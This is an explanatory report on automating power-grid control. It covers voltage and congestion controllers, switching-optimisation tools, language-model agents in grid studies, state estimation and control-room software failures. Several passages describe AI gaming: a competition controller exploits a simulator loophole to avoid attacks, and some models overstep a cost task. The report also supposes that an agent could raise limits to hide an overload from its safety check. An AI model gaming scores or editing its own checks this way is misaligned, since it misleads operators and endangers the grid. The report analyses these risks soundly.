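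Italy built a similar system with a national layer that adjusts the pilot substations' targets. As grids became more interconnected, a correction in one French zone increasingly disturbed neighboring zones, so western France moved to a version that calculates settings for several pilot substations together. Chinese provincial and regional grids widely use a system developed at Tsinghua University that redraws the zones as the grid's topology changes.

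All these systems make small adjustments, and new measurements soon show whether they worked. If the central software fails, the regulators at the plants continue to hold their last targets. The software cannot supply more reactive power than the plants have, so once the plants reach their limits, someone has to start another plant or switch in other equipment.

China has also tried voltage control based on machine learning. The best-documented case is in Jiangsu province, where researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from the score each one receives. Around 2020 they installed a prototype in the provincial control centre, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculated voltage settings in less than a second.

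The team reported good results on snapshots of the real grid but did not show that the settings went to power plants without approval. Evidence that learning-based software dispatches a Chinese transmission grid by itself is even harder to find. China's long record of automatic voltage control comes from conventional optimisation, so it is weak evidence of how safely a learned controller would run.

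### Automatic congestion control in France and Germany

The French transmission system operator, RTE, has applied closed-loop control to overloaded lines, which control-room operators usually handle. Each of its zonal controllers manages a small part of the grid, mostly at the lower transmission voltages where many wind and solar farms connect. The controller measures the flows in its zone and predicts them over the next few steps. If a line is about to exceed its limit, the controller calculates the smallest reduction in wind or solar output that will prevent it. In zones equipped for it, the controller may also use a battery or change the grid topology. It then measures the flows again and repeats the calculation.

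This method, called model predictive control, allows for delays. If a wind farm needs time to respond, the software counts the reduction it has already ordered and does not order it again. RTE can connect more wind and solar power before it builds new lines, because the farms have to cut output only when an overload threatens. However, the controller monitors only its own zone, and an action that relieves a line in that zone may push power onto a line outside it. RTE's control-room operators therefore remain responsible for the wider grid.

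German system operators want to act automatically after a fault so that they can order less redispatch as a precaution. The permitted overload may last only a few minutes or less, too short for a person to diagnose the fault and telephone several plants. The four German transmission system operators studied this approach in the InnoSys 2030 research project, largely through simulations and demonstrations.

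Large batteries, known in Germany as grid boosters, are one way to respond to a line failure. TransnetBW, the system operator in south-western Germany, designed a 250 MW grid booster at Kupferzell. If a line to the south fails, the battery can supply power beyond the bottleneck within seconds while generation north of the bottleneck falls by the same amount. The battery lasts about an hour, which gives control-room operators time to arrange ordinary redispatch.

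If the battery or its communications fail when the fault occurs, the remaining lines are already overloaded, so the system operator would need a second response ready, such as automatically disconnecting generators.

### Which traits the automatic functions share

Most of these functions have a narrow goal and only a few permitted actions. They usually get fast feedback, their effects are reversible, and something else takes over if they fail.

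| Function | Goal | Permitted action | Reversible? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | Area control error near zero | Move plants within their reserve | Yes, in minutes | Plants hold their last settings |
| Economic dispatch | Lowest cost within grid limits | Send new output targets | Yes, usually at the next run | Earlier targets or manual dispatch |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer | Cheapest balancing energy | Activate tertiary bids up to a threshold | Delivery ends after 15 minutes | Secondary reserve |
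| Remedial action scheme | Survive a listed fault | Disconnect named equipment | Slowly | Other protection |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Stop the frequency falling | Disconnect set blocks of customers | Slowly | The next block |
| Automatic voltage control | Pilot voltage on target | Change reactive power | Yes, in minutes | Regulators at the plants |
| RTE's zonal controllers | No overload in the zone | Limit wind and solar output; use batteries or switching | Mostly | Line protection |

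None of these traits is strictly necessary. Load shedding is hard to reverse, and the Optimizer's choices take longer to verify than those of the other functions. A fallback matters most where the software relies on a forecast, since some forecasts will be wrong.

Planned switching has clear steps and few permitted actions at each one, but it is harder to automate than this suggests. If software energizes a line while a repair crew is touching it, operating another breaker will not undo the harm. Substation measurements may not show whether everyone has left, so the control-room operator needs confirmation from the crew. Automation would need an equally reliable way to get that confirmation.

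Restoration after a blackout has a weaker fallback, because there may be no healthy grid nearby to compensate for a mistake. It also combines several goals, such as restarting power plants, supplying hospitals and keeping a small, fragile grid stable. Parts of it can still become much faster. Netzwoche's *SBB beschleunigen Wiederherstellung der Bahnstromversorgung nach Black-outs* (2026) reports that a new system will let the Swiss railways restore their power supply in minutes instead of hours. The railway mainly supplies its own trains, whereas a national grid has to reconnect millions of users through many separate companies.

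Redispatch has most of these traits. Its effects are measurable within minutes, and a plant can usually return to its earlier output. But on a large grid the software has to choose among many plants and switching actions, some of which belong to other companies and may cause overloads on their networks. Bulletin's *Innovative Ansätze für koordinierte Netzsicherungsrechnungen* (2026) describes a Swiss attempt to coordinate such choices between Swissgrid and two large distribution companies. The software exchanges results between their grid models until the results are consistent, and it has a recovery mode that does not guarantee the best solution. The team has tested it as a proof of concept on static data.

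## Testing whether software can make the decisions operators still make

Control-room operators can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, but this costs money for as long as it lasts. Switching can sometimes move the power onto other lines at almost no cost, but the best arrangement is hard to find. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by the British system operator NESO, manual methods become difficult once operators have to combine two or three switching actions. Software ought to be better at finding such combinations, so switching is a good test of whether it could take over decisions that people still make.

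### The size of the search

A typical substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines, transformers and power plants connect. A switch called the coupler can join them so that the substation acts as a single point. If an operator opens the coupler, power arriving on one busbar can no longer leave on the lines attached to the other. It has to take a different route through the grid, which may relieve an overloaded line without any change in generation.

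Each of the substation's *n* elements can connect to either busbar, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Exchanging the names of the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so half of these are duplicates and the real number is

2ⁿ ÷ 2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹.

A substation with ten elements has up to 512 arrangements. Combinations across substations multiply, so two such substations have up to 262,144 and three have about 134 million. Many are useless, for example because they leave a busbar with only one line, but software must test the rest for N-1 security. On a grid with 186 lines, testing every line failure for every combination at two substations would take about 49 million power-flow calculations. The best arrangement may also change within the next hour as the wind changes.

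How long this takes depends on the type of calculation. A full alternating-current (AC) power flow gives voltages and reactive power as well as the useful power on each line, but its equations are non-linear, so the software has to solve them by repeated approximation. A simplified version, called a DC power flow although it still models an AC grid, assumes all voltages are normal and ignores reactive power and losses. NESO says the AC version is 18 times slower for a grid the size of Britain's. It says the DC result is typically within 1–2% of the AC result, but the error can reach about 25%.

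The DC version also allows a shortcut. If line *b* fails, the new flow on line *a* is approximately

flow on *a* + *L* × flow on *b*,

where *L* is the share of *b*'s power that moves to *a*. In the earlier example of two parallel lines carrying 700 MW each, *L* is 1 and the surviving line carries 1,400 MW. If a third route took 30% of the diverted power, *L* would be 0.7 and the surviving line would carry 1,190 MW. The software can estimate each failure with one multiplication and does not have to solve the whole grid again.

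### Three ways to choose an action

Optimisation starts with an explicit goal, such as minimising the load on the most heavily loaded line, and a list of permitted actions. The software removes arrangements that break a rule, calculates the power flows for the rest, ranks those arrangements, and recalculates the best few with a full AC power flow. If the list is too long to test in full, a mixed-integer program can search on/off choices and continuous quantities together, although NESO says this takes more computing.

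Reinforcement learning, which the researchers in Jiangsu used for voltage control, does most of its computation during training, before the software is used. For switching, the simulator scores an action higher if the lines stay within their limits. Over many simulated weeks, the software adjusts its policy, the rule that turns the flows it observes into an action. Once trained, it can respond in a fraction of a second because it no longer has to search through possible actions. Developers often shorten the list of actions first, or begin by training the policy to imitate a slower search program.

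A language-model agent combines the kind of model behind a chatbot with ordinary grid software. The model receives a goal in words and writes a command, such as one to disconnect a line in a simulation. Another program checks and runs the command, and the results go back to the model, which chooses the next step. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent built on the older GPT-4o used conventional software to simulate a line outage, found excessive voltage at two points, lowered the generators' settings and reran the power flow to confirm that the problem was gone.

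### Keeping a simulated grid running

In 2019, RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors submit software that must keep a simulated grid supplied while demand, wind and solar output change and lines fail. The first grid had only 14 substations. A leading entry that year combined reinforcement learning with imitation, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

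Later competitions used larger grids, and competitors added more conventional methods. By 2022, one team was combining redispatch with the kind of look-ahead search that AlphaZero uses in chess. An agent derived from the 2023 winner mixes switching, adjustments to generation and hand-written safety rules. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) calls it strong but highly specialised, tailored to one set of actions.

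*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries in the 2026 edition. The simulated grid had 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 62 generators. When a line is overloaded or soon will be, the controller draws possible switching actions from a library of 907 arrangements and adds possible changes to generation and storage. It simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead with a full AC power flow and chooses the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch.

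The controller completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the final test. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, so speed was not a problem on a grid of this size. It failed about once every 11 weeks, which would be intolerable on a real grid, but the test was much harsher than normal operation because the simulator tried to disconnect a line in each of three regions roughly every 32 hours. In a separate set of 764 scenarios, the controller completed 706, compared with 152 for a baseline that took no action.

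Part of that success came from a loophole in the simulator, which cancels an attack if one of the region's target lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one line disconnected in each region when loading is low enough, which cut the number of attacks in the 764 scenarios from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, lightning could still strike a region with a line already disconnected, and the missing line would leave the grid weaker. The controller still completed 679 scenarios when the team switched this tactic off, so the loophole was not the main reason for the good result.

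The team also tried learned components that suggested actions, ranked them or chose one directly. None brought a detectable improvement, and the version that chose directly did worse after training than before. These results come from one team using particular models, but they weaken the idea that reinforcement learning makes automatic switching possible. The controller, which has run only in a simulator, worked mainly because it could simulate the consequences of its actions.

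### Advice for the day ahead

Optimisation has come closer to real operations. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, developed a tool for a congested part of its 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it prepares a switching schedule for the next day:

1. It calculates DC power flows for every permitted arrangement and every period of the day, both with all equipment in service and after each contingency. At most three couplers may be open at once.
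2. It selects arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It links them into schedules. Heavy loading and frequent switching both add to a schedule's cost, and the software looks for the cheapest path through the day. It repeats this with different weights, because no single balance between the two is correct.
4. It groups similar schedules and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
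5. It checks these with an AC power flow in the commercial program that TenneT already uses for operations.
6. Control-room operators compare the schedules on a dashboard and decide which to use, if any.

Relatively simple schedules often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, enough to bring a line from 110% of its limit back to 100% or less. In one example, switching at two substations in the morning removed the forecast overloads in all but one period. The tool also improved on the schedules that operators often considered, but Viebahn and colleagues left the detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article.

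The full search took too long for daily use, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar schedules every evening. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist that it could update about once a month. Each day, the software ran only the AC check on that shortlist and displayed the results. TenneT has shown that the software can give useful advice with real grid models and forecasts. Any switching that followed still required a person, and Viebahn and colleagues do not say how often operators followed the recommended schedules.

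NESO found other tools at a similar stage. With EPRI and the consultancy EY, it interviewed six software vendors and nine system operators, and counted 13 system operators with at least partly operational tools. The best financial result comes from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. A tool that advises MISO on congestion has saved $100 million, according to NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025).

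The same review found no tool that handles overheating, voltage and stability together, automatically and accurately, across a large grid. Most tools use DC calculations to find a switching action, then check it with an AC power flow. Even then, a search on a very large grid can take 2 to 15 minutes. In the two-line example, where the control-room operator had five minutes to react to a fault, such a search might finish too late unless the software had prepared an answer in advance.

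NESO also found that the tools were not connected to the energy management system or SCADA, and that most vendors had to maintain a separate copy of the grid model. NESO does credit the vendor product it rated best for ease of use with "automated execution for 95%" of switching actions, but does not say whether the software switches live equipment. Since NESO says elsewhere that current tools are confined to test environments or limited control room support, the figure probably refers to automation within the software.

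The possible savings depend on how many actions a system operator is willing to combine. NESO expects combinations of two or three to save 1–3% of its balancing costs. Those costs were £2,506 million in 2023/24, so its estimate of £75 million a year is the top of that range. University studies have found that congestion costs could fall by up to 50%, but this required long calculations and more simultaneous switching than a control-room operator could practically carry out. The need for so much switching is partly an argument for closing the loop, because software could send a long series of commands much faster than a person, though it would also have more opportunities to make a mistake.

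NESO plans to have a first tool for overheating problems by March 2028, if it agrees funding, and to cover voltage and stability as well by 2036. It describes these tools as decision support. Work towards full automation would cost an estimated £50–100 million, which is modest compared with the possible savings. The timetable of about ten years suggests that no complete product is ready to install.

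### Language models that run grid studies

Language-model agents are newer, and researchers have mostly tested them on the studies engineers do before anyone switches equipment. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same three tasks, using a synthetic 200-bus grid that represents part of Illinois. Each model ran each task once.

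The first task was a trick question that asked the models to lower the cost of generation by adjusting the output of running power plants, which were already running as cheaply as possible. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they found no saving. GLM and DeepSeek instead changed which plants were running and cut the cost by 37% and 35%. The running plants had a lot of spare capacity, and the instructions did not say how much of it to keep. An operator would have wanted to know what would replace that spare capacity if a large plant failed.

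The models then had to find the most critical single-line outages. All four identified the most expensive one, on the connection to a nuclear plant, which would raise costs by 21.6%. But two other outages left the software with no workable solution, which can mean a blackout. Sonnet missed both, and the other three models each missed one. Konjicija and Peleš suggest that the models prioritized cost because the prompt mentioned it first. A conventional program that tried every outage in turn would not have had this problem, and control rooms already run such programs every few minutes.

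The third task was to test the grid against a range of wind conditions. All four models solved it in three steps, using a program that calculated the conditions in parallel.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose which line outages to examine when they cannot examine them all. The 39-bus test grid had 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous line outages. Each method could check only 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. The results are averages over eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

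| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Check the lines that already carry the heaviest loads | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than random choice but worse than a simple rule, even though it had a tool that ranked pairs by that rule. Its result also varied widely between versions of the grid. The agents could also propose redispatch to reduce the danger, but none of the language models did. The limit of 80 checks was artificial, since a computer can easily calculate all 1,035 pairs on such a small grid. But on a large grid with three or four simultaneous failures, some way of choosing which combinations to check is unavoidable.

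Models did better when researchers laid out the steps. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico et al., 2026), co-written by PJM board member Le Xie, tested whether six models could rank ten short circuits by danger, simulate the worst three and compare countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small Qwen model never completed the task. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures were errors in operating the simulation program, not in judging the danger. The successful commercial models typically finished in 6 to 12 minutes, which is fast enough for planning but too slow for many emergencies.

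In another task, the agents had to repair an unstable model of a solar plant by adjusting four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded ten times out of ten, usually on the first attempt, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded nine times. This is skilled engineering work, but the agents knew in advance which four settings they could change.

Some of these failures may already be out of date. In November, *AgentiGrid* (2026), a study whose agent has the same name as Konjicija and Peleš's, reported correct commands and conclusions in all 120 sessions with four models. The task was relatively simple, and 120 clean sessions are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%, but they are much better evidence of consistency than single runs. Better models may also help indirectly. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help program and test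 their controller. A language model that helps engineers write a conventional switching program may be more useful than one that chooses the switches itself, because the engineers can test the finished program before putting it into use.

Agents are still weak at switching. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) counted five grid-specific agent systems in June 2026 and noted that one needed a separate agent for each type of problem it resolved. It also criticised tests on old textbook grids with practically unlimited transmission capacity, because a grid without congestion does not test whether software can manage it.

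Testing with system operators' own models and data would be more realistic. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes how to connect agents to RTE's study software. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), an agent completed 93.7% of its tasks on a digital copy of the Greek transmission grid. None of the language models in these tests switched equipment on a live grid.

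### From a good average to a live grid

A high average score can hide a failure that outweighs all the successes. In an invented example, software saves £5,000 in an ordinary hour but makes a £60 million mistake once in 10,000 hours. Over those 10,000 hours it saves £50 million and loses £60 million. A 100-hour trial would have a 99% chance of missing the mistake and showing a steady saving of £5,000 an hour. The same weakness appeared on a small scale in the four models that found the most expensive outage on the Illinois grid but missed at least one unworkable outage.

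Results from small tests can also be misleading. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' software used ten scenarios to choose which lines to keep open. An alternative set of lines scored 16.5 points higher in one phase of the competition but 4.2 points lower in the next. The controller's overall score fell from 72.9 to 64.4 between the two phases, although it completed more scenarios. The team has not found the cause.

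Real grids also change as system operators build lines, close power plants and take equipment out for maintenance. NESO lists fragility to network changes and lower accuracy on unseen data among the general weaknesses of machine learning. A policy trained on one grid may need retraining when a new substation opens. Optimisation copes better because it calculates from the current grid model each time, but its library of good arrangements can still become outdated.

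The simulator leaves out some dangers entirely. A DC power flow could not have shown the excessive voltage behind the Iberian blackout, because it assumes that voltages are normal. An AC power flow calculates voltages, but only for the state in which the grid settles. It doesn't show whether the grid will reach that state after a short circuit, when generators can lose step with one another within seconds. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a 160-millisecond short circuit on one line made the grid unstable, while 200-millisecond short circuits on two other lines did not. Detecting this instability requires a dynamic simulation, which follows the grid through time and needs much more computing. Software that chooses a topology only by line loading might move the grid closer to instability without warning.

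Other considerations are hard to write into a goal. TenneT's operators prefer to keep all couplers closed and to switch as rarely as possible. GridOptions includes both preferences because its developers worked closely with the control room. Operators also asked the tool to mark equipment that nobody can switch remotely, since a schedule may otherwise depend on sending someone to a substation. A person on shift may also know that a breaker has been unreliable or that a repair crew is running late. Developers can add each of these once someone mentions it, but they cannot be sure that the list is complete.

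Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared their controller with other programs and with doing nothing, and Mylonas and colleagues compared language models with simple rules. Neither team gave experienced operators the same problems, so their results show where software fails but not whether it fails more often than the staff it would replace. Operators miss rare events too, and they cannot compare thousands of arrangements.

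### Checking an action before it happens

Supporters of automation have a good reply to many of these objections. The software that proposes actions does not have to be reliable if a separate power-flow program tests each proposal and blocks the bad ones. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller includes an existing program that optimises generation and storage. On its own, this program completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than doing nothing. Inside the controller, where a simulation tested its proposals first, it was one of the most valuable parts, and removing it reduced completed scenarios from 706 to 631.

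Such checks can also prevent weak language models from taking unsafe actions. *FLARE* (2026) tested small models on restoring power in a local distribution network, with incomplete information about its condition. A power-flow check rejected 15,706 of their proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action got through. The models were much weaker than the best available, so the number of bad proposals is a poor guide to how newer ones would perform, but the check would work the same way with any model.

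But "safe" here means safe according to the simulator. If the power-flow program does not model stability, it can approve an action that makes the grid unstable. The simulator may also test only the final arrangement of the grid. A plan with five switching operations passes through four intermediate arrangements, and one of them may overload a line even if the final one is secure. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) predicts this failure for agents that carry out switching sequences, but does not report observing it. A system operator can guard against it by checking every step and deciding in advance what the software should do if a breaker fails to move partway through the sequence.

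The check also needs limits that the software cannot change. Konjicija and Peleš's agent can alter a line's thermal rating and the permitted voltages, and the program then looks for violations of the altered limits. This is useful in a planning study, where an engineer may want to know what a stronger line would achieve. In a control room, however, the agent could make an overload disappear from the check by raising the line's rating. Konjicija and Peleš do not report that any model did so.

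If an agent misses a dangerous outage, it proposes no action for a check to reject, so operators still have to run their normal contingency analysis independently. Developers may also leave some actions unchecked. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller opens its chosen lines without first simulating the result, and they acknowledge that it may open lines when doing so is unsafe.

Finally, the checking program needs accurate data on the grid's current state. In the competition, part of the same controller read the grid's connections from a copy that did not update, so it kept using the original topology after the switches had moved. Its AC simulations started from the current state, so they could still catch a bad proposal. If they had also relied on the outdated copy, they would have approved actions based on the old topology.

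## Checking the data and the connection to existing control software

Wrong meter readings, like an outdated topology, can cause software to take the wrong action even when its arithmetic is correct. On the two parallel lines in the earlier example, software with accurate readings would remove 400 MW of the 1,400 MW flow. If faulty meters show 1,000 MW, the software does nothing, and losing one line then overloads the other. If they show 1,800 MW, the software removes 800 MW and wastes 400 MW of wind power.

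ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that wrong input data in its dispatch software caused most of the anomalies in its real-time market prices. Its existing checks are slow and prone to error, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that compares the inputs with the prices to find such errors sooner.

### How state estimation finds a bad reading

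State estimation is the main defence against bad measurements. It looks for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings at once. Once the software has the voltages, it can calculate what every meter ought to show. The usual method, weighted least squares, chooses the state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*J(x)* = sum of ((*z* − *h(x)*) ÷ *σ*)²

Here *z* is a meter's reading, *h(x)* is what the meter should show if the grid is in state *x*, and *σ* (sigma) is the typical size of the meter's random error. Dividing by *σ* gives accurate meters more influence than less accurate ones.

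Suppose three meters measure the same flow, each with a *σ* of 2 MW, and they read 100, 102 and 130 MW. Since the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is their average, 110.7 MW.

| Reading | Difference from the estimate | Contribution to *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | −10.7 MW | 28.4 |
| 102 MW | −8.7 MW | 18.8 |
| 130 MW | +19.3 MW | 93.4 |
| Total | | about 141 |

With three readings and one unknown, ordinary random errors would push *J* above 9.2 only 1% of the time. A value of 141 means that something is wrong, but it does not show which meter is bad.

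To find the faulty meter, the software examines the residuals, which are the differences in the middle column. It divides each residual by the size normally expected from random error and treats a result above about 3 as suspicious. The results for the three meters are 6.5, 5.3 and 11.8, so all three look faulty. The two good meters fail the test because the bad one has pulled the estimate away from their readings. The software therefore removes only the worst reading and repeats the estimate. The new estimate is 101 MW, and *J* falls to 0.5, well below the limit of 6.6 for two readings.

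Few lines have three meters measuring the same flow. Most of the redundancy in the measurements comes from physical constraints. The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, and the flow must be nearly the same at both ends of a line. Meters on neighbouring lines can therefore reveal a fault in a meter that has no duplicate.

### Where the check fails

With only two meters, reading 100 and 130 MW, the estimate is 115 MW and both residuals are 15 MW. The software can detect that one reading is wrong but can't identify which. With a single meter and no related measurements nearby, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual and *J* are both zero whether the meter shows 100, 130 or 1,000 MW. Engineers call this a critical measurement, and no statistical test can check it. A system operator would have to install another meter or at least set limits on plausible values.

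Errors that agree are also hard to find. If two of the three meters have the same wrong scaling and read 130 MW while the third correctly reads 100 MW, the software discards the correct reading. *J* then drops to zero, a better fit than three accurate meters would normally give. An attacker who falsifies several readings consistently could exploit the same weakness.

A wrong breaker status does more damage than a noisy meter because it changes *h(x)*, the calculation the software uses to check every nearby reading. Suppose one of the two parallel lines has tripped and the other now carries all 1,400 MW, but a faulty contact still shows the tripped line as connected. The meters correctly show 1,400 MW and zero. In the software's model, two identical connected lines must share the flow equally, so the best fit is 700 MW on each. With a *σ* of 10 MW, *J* is 9,800.

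The test has found a conflict, but deleting a reading, the usual remedy, makes the estimate worse. If the software deletes the reading of zero, it estimates 1,400 MW on both lines, and if it deletes the other reading, it estimates zero on both. Contingency analysis would then simulate the loss of a line that is already out of service. A good program would probably catch such an obvious case, since a connected line with no flow is suspicious and other meters would help reveal the error. The error is much harder to spot on a lightly loaded line or one with few meters.

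Sometimes the calculation does not converge, which means that repeated approximation fails to settle on an answer. This is rare in Texas, where ERCOT's state estimator converged more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, according to Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in ERCOT's area. But an estimate can converge and still be wrong. The measurements most important to the estimator were available only 92.4% of the time. The software can often fill such gaps from other readings, which leaves less redundancy for detecting errors.

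### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, began when state estimation and alarms failed. A joint US-Canadian task force published the official report in April 2004.

Shortly after noon, the state estimator at MISO, which monitored much of the Midwest, stopped producing accurate results because its data did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the problem by about 13:00, and then forgot to turn the trigger back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but by then a line in Ohio had also tripped without its status reaching the software, and the estimator again failed to produce a solution. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

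Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had failed at 14:14, and the company's control-room operators did not know for more than an hour. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its major lines sagged into trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. Staff in other control rooms telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the FirstEnergy operators had seen no alarms and did not take the calls seriously enough. Investigators also blamed the company for failing to trim the trees and for not understanding how vulnerable its grid was.

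The case offers evidence both for and against automation. Software that read breaker positions directly from SCADA would not have needed the alarms and might have responded to the first line trip. But if the software had relied on MISO's estimator, it would have had no sound basis for acting for most of the afternoon, and it could have stopped safely only if it had checked when the estimator last produced a valid result.

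### How often control-room software fails now

Energy management systems still fail regularly, but rarely with serious consequences. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. None of the 2024 failures caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer supply. In 27 cases, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. In another ten, the control room lost state estimation or contingency analysis.

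The average failure between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes. NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, or about 42 minutes of failure a year. However, an incident enters this category only if it significantly impairs operating decisions for at least 30 minutes, according to the *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) from MRO, the reliability body for much of the central United States and two Canadian provinces. A ten-minute failure therefore does not count, and while a person can often wait that long, software that has to act within minutes of a line fault cannot.

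Software was the largest cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. Several control rooms ran their main servers at a different site and lost everything when the link between the sites failed, sometimes because a network licence had expired. Another control room lost monitoring and control after staff replaced a broken satellite clock and set up the time signal wrongly. In a case from RTO Insider's *Lessons Learned*, antivirus software made a utility's control system unusable.

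Based on lessons from a communication failure between control centres, PJM (2025) recommends keeping the servers where operations staff work and improving the regular "heartbeat" signals that show whether each server is still running. It also warns against "split-brain" logic, which can occur when two servers lose contact and each takes over because it no longer receives the other's signal. In advisory mode, operators might see two conflicting recommendations. In a closed loop, both servers might order the same 200 MW reduction, resulting in a total reduction of 400 MW.

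The clean record of 2024 does not show that a closed loop could fail as harmlessly. When an energy management system stops, the grid usually stays secure for a while without new action, and people can telephone power plants, substations and neighbouring control rooms. A system operator that relies on fast automatic action gives up part of that margin. In the earlier example, it could leave 200 MW of extra flow on the two lines because a remedial action would follow any fault. If the software fails, that action may not happen, and someone has to remove the 200 MW at once by other means.

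### Outage requests in California

Some of the data that control software needs comes from forms that people fill in. A company that wants to take a line or power plant out of service submits a request listing the equipment, dates and other details. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses these requests in its market software and reliability studies. If a request for one of the two parallel lines has the wrong date, the software may plan to send 1,400 MW through a single line.

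CAISO staff check each request against internal records and run simulations before anyone relies on it, although CAISO could let requests pass straight into those other systems. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for CAISO, compare the process to airport security because a single wrong entry can have serious consequences.

CAISO handles a large volume of outage requests because it also oversees reliability for much of the western United States. According to Khuhro, it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing requests for each day of outages. A request can go through several rounds of review, starting 90 to 120 days ahead, and must be complete by the time it reaches the control room.

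CAISO and OATI began with a pilot that used language models to find anomalies in new requests and suggest next steps from past cases and written procedures. The tool now analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, including checks on the grid model and market impact. Reviewers have the results, and the evidence behind each recommendation, when they start work. They can also find a procedure or substation diagram in seconds instead of minutes, and a new display shows each area's spare capacity.

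The pilot changed the order of the work more than it changed who decides. Software now reads every request first, and people can spend their time on the ones it flags. Neither account reports how many faulty requests the tool missed or how much the 40 hours fell, so the tool's speed is much better documented than its accuracy. A missed error also matters more if reviewers come to look only at flagged requests.

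PJM had less success with a similar task. *Insights From PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* describes an attempt to identify which outage requests involved switching on new equipment for the first time. Such requests were rare, and those from each company needed different preparation before the software could classify them. PJM decided that the process was too complex for daily use and left the decision to people. The attempt, in 2024, used older machine-learning methods. Language models handle varied wording better, which may help explain why CAISO got further.

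### What AI needs from a system operator's data

PJM and ERCOT both have plenty of data, but much of it is in poor shape for AI. ERCOT calls its own data "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access", and says fixing this should be its top priority. It identifies four obstacles:

- The data sit on separate computer systems.
- Staff in one department may not have access to another department's database.
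- Responsibility for the data needs clearer rules.
- Some data are not detailed, recent or accurate enough for the intended use.

The last point depends on what the software will do. Hourly readings may be enough to train a demand forecast but are useless for relieving an overload within minutes. ERCOT also notes that data may need more protection and backup once critical decisions depend on them. A weather feed previously used only for reports might then need a second supplier, which would make the application more expensive.

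A model can make wrong predictions from accurate measurements if conditions have changed since it was trained. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4%. A forecast based on earlier habits would have been too high, even though the meters were working correctly. PJM warns that a model's performance can decline gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain the model or fall back on another method. It abandoned a promising model for forecasting power exchanges with neighbouring grids because nobody was assigned to maintain it.

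Data centres are a newer example. American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest reliability report, describes two occasions in 2025 when data-centre customers cut their consumption by more than 1,000 MW. State estimation can measure such a customer's demand accurately just before a fault, but if the model treats that demand as constant, the simulated result of the fault will be wrong. Operators would receive the same wrong forecast, but they may know from experience how a particular customer tends to react.

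### Several models of the same grid

System operators usually keep more than one model of their grid. The control room's model must include every breaker because staff switch them. Planning models often combine all the connected equipment at a substation into one point, which is simpler and faster to calculate. If someone opens the coupler between the substation's two busbars, the control room's model has two points where the planning model still has one. A program that uses the planning model therefore cannot represent or check this action.

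The models may also differ by accident. An engineer may enter a line's new rating in one database on Monday and in another on Friday. If the rating has fallen from 1,000 to 800 MW, software using the old figure can approve flows up to 200 MW above the new limit until Friday. The same substation may also have different names in the two models, so a recommendation that is correct in one may refer to the wrong equipment, or to none, in the other. Most vendors of switching tools maintain separate copies of the model, which makes such differences more likely.

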